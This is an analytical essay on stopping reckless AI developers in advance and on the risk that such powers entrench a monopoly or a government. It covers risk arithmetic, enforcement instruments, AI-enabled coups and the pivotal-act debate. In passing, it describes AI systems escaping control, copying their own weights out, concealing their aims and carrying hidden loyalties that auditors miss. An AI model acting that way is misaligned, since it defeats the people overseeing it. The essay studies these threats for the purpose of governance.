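# Preventive containment of reckless AI developers and the risk of monopoly and entrenched power

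## What is preventive containment, and why is it proposed?

Preventive containment means stopping an AI developer, or its AI system, before any harm occurs, because the risk is judged too high. Reactive containment begins only after the system or its developer has started to cause harm. Both approaches are also used outside AI. Regulators prevent harm by keeping untested medicines off the market, and courts respond to harm by awarding damages when an approved medicine injures people.

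Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Supporters of prevention argue that some failures of such models would leave nobody in a position to react. An AI system might help a small group to build a pandemic virus, or slip out of its developer's control, and no later fine or court order would undo the damage. (Whether a particular model could do either is usually in dispute, and much of the trouble starts there.)

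The idea has moved from researchers' essays into politics. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In early December, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want public favour and to set the terms of their own safety rules. A company can want regulation both for safety and for its own advantage, and it is seldom possible to tell from its public statements which matters more to it.

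### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the case at length in 2022. Karnofsky distinguishes cautious developers, who take misalignment seriously, from incautious ones. Misalignment is the danger that an AI system ends up with aims its makers never intended. A cautious company close to having a very powerful system faces two risks. It may cause a catastrophe itself if it deploys in haste ("action risk"), but if it holds back, someone less careful may deploy a similar system anyway ("inaction risk"). Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the runners.

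A company's own caution is therefore not enough. Karnofsky argues that, at any given moment, cautious actors together need the power to "contain" incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment thus includes both prevention and reaction, and how much prevention it requires depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If safe AI systems can find and patch the security holes that a dangerous one would exploit, reacting may be enough. If a dangerous system could do catastrophic damage even against safe systems with several times its resources, cautious actors have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment beforehand. In that case, Karnofsky contemplates governments suppressing AI development by whatever means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention.

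It also follows that cautious developers cannot abstain from building AI, because reckless developers would then own the strongest systems. So an argument for restraining reckless developers is also an argument for cautious ones to stay ahead.

In theory, an actor should deploy when holding back is riskier than going ahead, but Karnofsky acknowledges that every actor will find it easy to believe its own systems are safer than other people's. Karnofsky therefore wants a high bar for going first. The essays work through a scenario with an imaginary company and an imaginary international agency, and assume that both are good actors who see each other as such. They leave open how the two would decide who counts as cautious enough. Both simplifications are fair in a planning exercise, but anyone worried about abuse of the power will want to examine them first.

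Anthropic has since used similar reasoning in its own rules. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops this commitment on the grounds that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough.

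A developer can run such a risk without being foolish or ill-intentioned. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the catastrophe falls on winner and loser alike. Because the loss is part of every player's payoff, it gives none of them a reason to let the other win, and they race as if it did not exist, however large it is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a milder result, in which each company bears some but not all of the hazard that its speed adds. In Gan's baseline, averaging over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, and the hazard that companies do not bear themselves accounts for the rest. In both models the players go faster than is good for them as a group, so someone outside the race has a reason to step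 in.

### The arithmetic of the least careful developer

Suppose that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the risks are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world gets through only if every developer does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all developers together. Take five developers at 2% each and a sixth at 20% (the numbers are invented). The product is 0.98⁵ × 0.80, or about 0.72, so the total risk is about 28%. Without the sixth developer it is about 10%. Halving the risk at all five careful companies, which might take years of work, only brings the total down to 24%, whereas getting the sixth down to 2% brings it to 11%. Anyone with limited time and staff will go to the sixth developer first.

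Sixteen developers with a 2% risk each also have a combined risk of about 28%, even though none of them is reckless. By this arithmetic, removing any developer, even a careful one, reduces the total risk, and the safest number of developers above zero is one. Someone who wants a monopoly can therefore use the formula as easily as someone who wants safety.

Much then depends on the independence assumption, which is false in several ways. Developers train their models by similar methods, so the models may share an undiscovered flaw. In the extreme case, the five careful developers all fail together or not at all, and the careless sixth fails whenever they do. The total risk is then the largest single risk, 20%, and it drops to 2% without the sixth. There is still a case for stopping the careless developer, but not for reducing the number of careful ones, since removing four of the five would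 not change the total risk.

Developers also learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024) discusses this for several AI subsystems inside one company. If staff catch one system making a competent attempt to copy its own weights (the model's numerical parameters) out of the company, they will presumably watch all similar systems more closely. If they also switch everything off until they have reviewed it, the risk is roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before they catch one. The same could hold between companies if they tell each other about near misses. Simply calculating the chance that at least one developer fails, without accounting for this learning, would then overstate the danger.

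Then there is the race itself. In Gan's model a developer's risk depends on how fast it goes. The hazard at each moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the model, Ḟ the speed at which capability rises, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Part of the danger, h, comes from having a model of a given capability in use. Another part, k · Ḟ, comes from pushing on to a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and safety knowledge shrinks both. Three racing companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. A common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These are illustrations: the 75% is an input, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

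The effect of containment depends on how other developers respond when someone stops one of them. In Gan's main case, each company races harder when there are more competitors, so removing one might lead the rest to slow down. But when a single company chooses to slow down, its rivals slow down by less, and Gan notes that with a different prize they might not reinforce its restraint at all. The benefit of stopping the sixth developer could therefore be larger than the 18 percentage points in the example, or much smaller.

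Apart from the issue of independence, the formula also leaves out the harm that whoever stops the sixth developer may do with the same power.

### Who counts as reckless

The 20% figure is someone's estimate. Calling a developer reckless means judging that it is running an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and that judgement may be mistaken or insincere. A mistaken judgement could stop a developer that would not have caused the feared harm, or fail to stop one that does.

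In practice, people often judge whether an AI developer is reckless by the safety documents it publishes. Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document on how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies have followed, and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks. A company that doesn't publish safety documents is easy to accuse. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting from its competitor xAI "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Sixteen months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) ran the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public".

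Outside graders have not settled the matter either. The Future of Life Institute compares companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but also urges the company to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. The French company Mistral, which releases open weights that anyone with enough computing power can run, complained that the index penalises this approach. Mistral also warned, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that a handful of companies could decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

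Anthropic (2026), in a framework for legislators, tries to replace the epithet with a checklist. The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of arithmetic steps) to train a model, and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A government agency could then act on four grounds:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports;
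- its outside evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

A court can fairly easily check the grounds that concern reports and evaluators. The finding of "significant risk" is still a judgement, although the agency could not make it alone.

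### Instruments and holders

"Containment authority" means both the power to order or force a developer to stop and whoever holds that power. The measures available vary widely in severity.

| Instrument | What it does to the developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | It must test its models and report the results | A government; an international body |
| Licence | It may not train or release a model without permission | A government; an international body |
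| Recall | It must withdraw or restrict a model already in use | A government |
| Chip denial | It cannot buy or rent enough computing power | Chip and cloud companies; a government; a group of states |
| Sabotage | Somebody disables its systems, for example by cyberattack | A state; in principle, a company with strong AI |
| Military force | Somebody destroys or seizes its facilities | A state or a group of states, perhaps with an international mandate |

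Current American practice is near the top of the table. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies disagree on whether a failed test should lead to a ban. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, under which the evaluator cannot block a release, with Anthropic's, under which the government can block or reverse one, much as it does with aircraft. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have the government do most of the examining itself and keep emergency orders in reserve, subject to prompt court review.

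The US government has already used recall. In June 2026 it restricted two of Anthropic's most advanced models over the company's objections, as Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported. Recall does not work on models with open weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies. Anyone who fears such a model has to act before its release or restrict the chips used to run it. Karnofsky suggests that cloud companies could favour approved developers, and that chips could have features that let outsiders monitor them or shut them down.

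Sabotage does not require a statute. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the view that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any foreign AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. Such a project need not be reckless, because a rival's AI system may threaten a state's survival by working exactly as its makers intended.

### Three outcomes to fear

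The most familiar danger is a market monopoly. If safety rules or chip denial eliminate a company's competitors, that company sets prices and terms for everyone who depends on AI. Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public, and Axios expected Amodei's proposals to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

Another fear is that a domestic government could become impossible to remove. If officials can decide who may run advanced AI, they can keep it from opposition parties, newspapers and courts while using it themselves, and some researchers think AI could help them seize power outright. Their power would be entrenched if elections, courts, competition and rival states could no longer reverse it.

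One state may also come to dominate the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a decisive advantage through superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy, the outcome containment is meant to prevent. Karnofsky foresaw several actors making credible bids for lasting global dominance even after the danger of misaligned AI had passed. He thought a company might then help whichever coalition it considered beneficial.

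Corporate monopoly, entrenched government and dominance by one state need not arrive together. A monopolist may still obey the courts, and a state that dominates its neighbours may still hold honest elections at home. An antitrust case can break up a company, at least while the courts work, but there is no equivalent remedy against an entrenched government or a dominant state.

Prevention also makes abuse hard to prove. If an authority stops a project and no catastrophe follows, the outcome looks the same whether the project was deadly or harmless, and the developer can hardly show what its system would have done. The instruments that stop a dangerous project can also stop any other, because careful developers need the same chips and permission to release as careless ones, and their data centres are just as vulnerable to bombing.

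## How can the power to stop other developers become lasting power?

Stopping a dangerous project leads to lasting power only if the stopped developers fall behind while someone else carries on and uses the time to escape checks by courts, voters and competitors. No AI authority is known to have gone through this whole sequence. The argument that one could rests on incentives and on what advanced AI would let its owner do.

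### From discretion to a lead

Suppose a government agency may halt any developer that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Whether a risk is significant is a matter of judgement, so the agency has wide discretion over whom to stop.

A developer ordered to stop will want to see the evidence. The agency may have good reasons to refuse, since a full account of how a model helped testers design a virus would help other people design one. Some of the evidence may also come from spies or contain a competitor's trade secrets. If the agency withholds it, the developer has to defend itself without knowing the full case against it, and a judge who sees only a summary has to either trust the agency or overrule it without seeing the underlying evidence.

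The agency needs somebody to run its tests and explain the results, and it will probably turn to a company whose models it already trusts. The agency lets that company keep working, because halting it would leave the agency without testing tools. Customers of the halted developers switch to the company, so its income grows along with its technical lead. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect that a frontrunner with a large enough lead could prolong it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. A restriction that created the lead could therefore be followed by others that preserve it.

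A long enough lead brings means of control that nobody else has, such as better surveillance, hacking and political advice. If the agency or its supplier uses them to weaken the courts and the legislature, the next halt will meet less resistance than the last.

The power to stop other developers can become lasting power without anyone planning it. An official who sincerely believes that a developer is dangerous would take most of the same steps as one who wants to rid a friend of competitors, and outsiders could not tell the two apart for a long time.

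### Three months become twelve

Say that company A leads company B by three months, meaning that B would need three months of work to reach A's present level, and that both work at the same pace. If the authority halts B alone for nine months, A adds nine months of progress and its lead becomes twelve months. If the authority halts both, the lead stays at three. With L for the old lead and h for the length of each company's halt, the new lead is

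L′ = L + h(B) − h(A)

So the exemption creates the monopoly. Stopping everyone would leave the ranking unchanged, but exempting A quadruples its lead even though A is doing nothing better than before.

Real leads are about this size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when publicly available closed models first matched the scores of today's best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then. This measure counts calendar days, so it would keep rising even if the leader stopped too, whereas the example with A and B counts months of work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds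 a longer gap in hacking and computer security.

Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the authority's halt forbids A and B to release new models but lets them keep training and using them internally, their actual ranking will keep changing while the public ranking stays the same.

The example's weakest assumption is that A and B progress at the same pace. B may copy A's published methods faster than A invented them, or continue small experiments if the authority forbids only large training runs. Either would shrink the twelve-month lead. But A may also speed up, because AI does part of the work of AI research. If A's better models let it work twice as fast during the nine-month halt, it makes eighteen months' worth of progress, and its lead becomes 21 months, measured at the old pace. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath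 the AI Debate*, considers the extreme case, in which AI systems build better AI systems and the first country to reach that point might gain a durable advantage. Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that AI systems will reach this point by 2028.

Other companies also affect A's lead. If a company C is four months behind A and free to work, halting B raises A's lead over its nearest active rival from three months to four, not twelve. To give A a twelve-month lead, the authority would also have to halt C and any foreign developer of similar strength. One halt is therefore no great threat to competition when there are many strong rivals, and it matters most how many of them are still working.

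### Does the enforcer need the exemption?

The obvious defence of A's exemption is that an enforcer needs frontier AI to enforce. An agency with weak tools may not notice that a strong model is hiding its abilities, and may be unable to protect itself against the systems it is supposed to contain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept a version of this argument. They say outside auditors could miss a hidden loyalty in a model just because the auditors' own AI is weaker than the developer's.

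To police B during its halt, the agency needs models about as good as B's. A's models were already three months ahead when the halt began, so policing B does not justify nine more months of progress by A. A rival that the agency cannot stop, such as a secret or foreign project, could justify further progress, but only enough to keep pace with that rival. If the rival moves at half A's speed, A can slow down by half and keep its lead.

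Nor does the agency's need for a model give A a right to sell it, or to use it to build the next one. The agency could restrict the model to inspections, and it could buy from several suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend for all critical government systems. They also want several parties to monitor any use of AI for cyber defence, since someone who finds a security hole can exploit it instead of patching it. They admit that the two kinds of work look much alike, so an exemption "for enforcement only" would need close supervision by people who understand what the model is doing. (If a company did the stopping itself, by what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, enforcer and supplier would be one and the same.)

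Another approach is to let A continue but limit what it gains. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests two such rules for a leading developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. The leader would have to offer other businesses cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Under these rules A could not keep its lead to itself. But the weights rule fits awkwardly with containment, because it would require A to sell its older models to B, which the authority has just called reckless. The authority could limit that rule to models that are safe even in B's hands.

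### What a long lead could buy

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to turn up, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy.

In the simplest case, AI systems and robots loyal to one leader replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation the leader used to need. Strikes then lose their force too. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect such loyalty by default, since there would be pressure to make military AI obey the law. But they worry about ambiguity and haste. In one of their invented scenarios, an army buys robots during international tension and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first.

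The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until the army bought a model that had inherited it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, although according to a 2025 assessment, such deception was basic and easy to detect. Rivals are an important protection because when several companies have equally good models, their systems can monitor one another. If one company is far ahead, nobody else may be competent to inspect its work.

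Exclusive access to powerful AI is the danger most closely tied to containment. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use AI with superhuman skill at hacking, strategy or weapons design, with safety as the reason for excluding everyone else. In another scenario, a head of state puts all frontier development under a new agency, citing national security. With sole access to the agency's best systems, he wins elections by a landslide and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and claims emergency powers.

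These scenarios require AI that does not exist yet, able to surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The routes through open or secret loyalty also require governments and armies to have handed much of their work to AI. The historical evidence is indirect. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some of them carried out by a few battalions, but mature democracies have seldom had one. The paper attributes this largely to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions, a protection that automation would remove.

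Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup is possible even with several equally capable companies, and considerably more likely with only one. But spreading the technology is also dangerous. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* (2026), named after an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that once such abilities reach competitors and open models, a much smaller group could disrupt a state at a critical moment. As a middle way, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would share the most dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and more than one branch of government, and have each watch how the others use them. They most want to avoid these abilities having a single holder.

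### One project in place of several

If an authority halts every strong developer except A, the result is close to the Manhattan Project for AI that a US congressional commission has proposed. Forethought compared a single Western project of this kind with several competing ones on three counts.

A single project would have no Western competitor pushing it to rush. But companies also compete by exposing one another's faults and publishing safety research, and regulation might slow several of them down without a merger. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. By pooling its chips, the United States might get far enough ahead to pause at the critical time. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan, and Americans who had backed the project to beat China might not tolerate a pause.

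The effect of having a single project on security is similarly uncertain. One project has fewer systems to guard and can call on the government's best protection, but it is a more valuable target, and adversaries may attack sooner and with greater force.

The effect on power is clearer. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, the project would have less reason to sell good AI cheaply to everyone else, and it would work more closely with the president. A charter could require it to share its models and submit to oversight. Forethought objects that a project that had become very powerful could abandon these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

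The note concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain. It would be wrong, for instance, if governments could not secure several projects at once, if regulation failed to slow Western racing, or if somebody designed really robust checks on a single project. Its authors put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and acknowledge that a high enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh the danger from concentrated power. Much of the disagreement about containment is over which of these two risks is greater.

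A monopoly that arises from halting developers may well be worse than a planned merger, because legislators can debate a merger and attach conditions to it. If the authority only ever rules on the safety of one company after another, it is possible that no one will ever have to decide whether the remaining company should be the sole developer.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first must decide whose instructions it will follow, and that the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. It might disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project would then be a de facto world government, and containment would be one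 of its powers.

This scenario depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and needing little help from outside the project. The twelve months in the example could be decisive under those conditions, but would matter little if progress were slow. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to gain lasting power, because its own government has soldiers and can step in when it sees what is happening. A government project is harder to check, though other countries might still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they received a copy of the model. Partly for this reason, Forethought leans towards an international project led by democracies. It holds its recommendations weakly and calls the note a work in progress.

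### The case for spreading AI instead

Some critics conclude that nobody should have the power to decide who may build advanced AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of harm. A law requiring safe models would therefore leave the public with narrow, supervised services while a few companies kept the full versions. Those companies could use their models to build better ones, so the gap would widen. A licensing board that decided who could join them would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world" and an obvious target for regulatory capture.

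Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that licensing will have been unnecessary if AI stops improving, but that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will give control of it to very few people, and undoing that may be impossible. Howard also expects enforcement to become oppressive, because people can train a model by linking ordinary computers over the internet, and an authority would have to watch all such computers to prevent this. Howard would instead regulate the uses of AI, with liability for those who do harm and a duty to disclose any connection to sensitive infrastructure.

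Parts of Howard's argument have aged badly. Howard held that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But companies use their new models internally for months before releasing them, so development and use overlap. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate of less than a 1% chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. The dilemma still holds despite these errors, and rapid progress makes its second half more pressing. The fear that regulation would soon end open models has not come true. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that they are about four months behind closed ones.

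The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use the term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They expect these policies to fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The restrictions would also, they argue, leave the world relying on a few models, so one flaw could affect everything built on them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

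Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders, software companies would use AI to find and fix security holes before attackers exploit them, and several regulators would share the work instead of leaving it to one. They also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count predictions of AI catastrophe among those beliefs.

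The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to Thompson's essay, defines an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government procedure through emergency powers or executive orders. Preventive containment meets the first condition by definition, and a sudden order against a developer could meet all three. The paper predicts that, because rivals can match the best models within months, a government serious about restricting those models will next have to control open weights, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It argues that anyone proposing such powers should say in advance where they would stop.

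Their view has some historical support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This shows that a government can exaggerate the danger of a technology, and that such restrictions can be reversed, at least when the government has not used them to weaken the courts.

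Critics claim both that controls leak so badly that rivals catch up within months and that controls can produce a lasting monopoly. The same controls cannot do both at once, so the critics' argument depends on their prediction that controls will escalate. A government might begin with weak controls that do little for safety, then tighten them until they are strong enough to entrench someone.

### When one careless developer is enough

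Resilience works best against harm that people can survive and learn from. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people or groups have a model that could help them release a deadly virus, and that each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63%. Even if nearly all the holders are decent people, their decency doesn't reduce the danger unless it helps to stop the attempt.

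If society's defences stop 99 attempts in 100, the yearly chance of a disaster drops to about 1%. Restricting the model to ten holders, with no defences, lowers it further, to 0.1%. But if the weights leak from one of the ten and spread to everyone, the risk goes back up to 63%, because nobody has built the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on nonproliferation because it is brittle in this way. The 0.1% also leaves out the chance that one of the ten uses the model to seize power.

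The answer therefore depends on how good the defences can be, which probably varies with the danger. A software company can often send out a fix within days, and it can use the same AI as an attacker to find a security flaw first. With a new virus, a defence that arrives after the outbreak may come too late for many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control these without controlling AI.

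The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) doubts that such defences would hold against AI much more capable than people. Email filters stop ordinary fraudsters, but nobody would rely on them against a hostile intelligence service, and a superintelligent adversary would be more dangerous still. The group agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better.

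It also argues that the boldest actors set the pace, however careful everyone else is. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The owner briefly took Grok down, then restored it. The incident shows that a large company can be careless in public and carry on, but it was far from a catastrophe and gives little evidence of how likely one is.

On legitimacy, the AI Futures Project argues that governments should not dismiss risks because they are speculative. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, yet nobody treats that risk as zero. In early 2020, people dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic because it still rested on assumptions. The group says that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. This is a good argument for taking precautions,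 but it does not settle which ones, because it also applies to the speculative danger that a containment authority will entrench itself.

The two sides are closer on policy than they appear in their essays. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that making AI widely available could make a superintelligence harder to control. In 2026 they added that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended. So by their reasoning, a short halt could be useful if governments used the time to build those defences.

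*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint article by members of both camps, calls for independent audits and for preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. In the example, these measures would apply to company A as well as company B. Even if the danger from B's carelessness is reason enough to stop it at once, that is no reason to leave A unmonitored during the nine months in which A pulls ahead.

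## What happens if an AI company does the stopping itself?

In the example of companies A and B, a government agency ordered the stop and A benefited. A company with a strong enough AI system might act without an agency, using the system to make it impossible for anyone else to build a dangerous one. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, but most of the argument has been about stopping other developers. There is no public evidence that any company has attempted or plans such an act.

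### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known case for a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the technology will spread because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders all hold back, weaker developers will get there somewhat later. He concludes that restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

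If a careful company builds a system too weak to be dangerous, that system won't protect anyone from careless developers. Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is very safe but won't prevent Facebook's AI researchers (his stock example of a careless developer) from destroying the world six months later. So while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for something big enough to stop all the rest.

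Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't advocate this. Tiny machines would have to find chips all over the world, and he thinks that would be needlessly hard to make safe. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. When somebody proposes a way of making AI safe, he tests it by asking whether it would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Usually, he says, either the system couldn't do anything that powerful or the method wouldn't keep it safe. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", because if a harmless AI could stop every other developer, people could probably do it today without one.

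The argument is more a reason for despair than a plan, because the act requires a powerful and trustworthy system that Yudkowsky doubts anyone can build in time. His premise about catching up looks sound, since the best open models are now months rather than years behind the best closed ones. He is also right that most of the danger remains if a measure doesn't restrain the least careful developer.

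He says much less about what happens afterwards. People can make new chips, so burning the old ones would only delay the danger. The company would have to keep preventing chip production in every country for as long as the danger lasted. In the earlier formula for a company's lead, each rival's halt would then be endless and the company's own would be zero, so its lead would keep growing. Even a company with no wish to rule would end up with power over every government on this question, and probably on others.

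### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably cause it. But Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, denies that the first company should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that this would follow only if the company had to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

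Most of Critch's objections concern the harm that the intention does years before anyone can act on it. A company that intends to hack, sabotage or threaten its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions find these employees hard to work with and withdraw their support. As the company grows, its staff know one another less well, and a new colleague who believes, as most people do, in respecting other people's property starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. In a follow-up essay, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear employees who are willing to go along with such a plan, because they might use a stolen system against the company to serve their own idea of the greater good.

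Staff also leave for competitors and take their knowledge of the plan. The competitors then fear for their data centres, and for their own safety if an attack on the hardware goes wrong. If the winner is going to shut everyone else down, coming second is worthless, so they take more risks to come first. This fear would add to the commercial rivalry in Gan's model. If the company wins, its staff will feel pressure to use the system quickly, before anyone can shut them down or prepare a defence.

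Governments would have as much reason to be alarmed as competitors would. Some participants in the debate expected that as soon as a company acted, the nearest state would arrest its team and seize its AI. A company that expected this would want to hide its progress from the officials who should be supervising it.

Critch would like humanity to have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet or a country developing AGI irresponsibly. One example is a device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he opposes AI developers building and controlling those means. In the follow-up he proposes a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. One might design the pulse emitters, and others might install them in their own territory. Critch admits that this would take a great deal of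 coordination and does not promise that it would succeed.

### Is the alternative less frightening?

Yudkowsky responded to the follow-up by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are, and that a proposal can sound milder just because its author has left out the details.

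This is a fair reply to the example. A network that can disable any suspicious computer on Earth is a formidable power, and splitting up the work of building it doesn't settle who decides when to use it. But the two schemes still differ, because a state that controls the emitters on its own soil can refuse to fire them, while nobody could block the GPU burner. The reply also doesn't address how the intention affects rivals and staff, and that effect would be just as harmful even if both schemes were equally frightening.

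Other replies doubted that the process would ever happen. One reader of Critch's essay wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and thought that people consider acting alone only because they have no hope of persuading the United Nations or anyone else. Another commenter challenged Critch to start with something easier, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A third feared that stigma would keep people from thinking pivotal acts through, and that a company would then improvise one at the last minute. That commenter thought that if anything saves the future, there is a 2–5% chance that it will be a distributed process. An opponent in the same exchange gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds.

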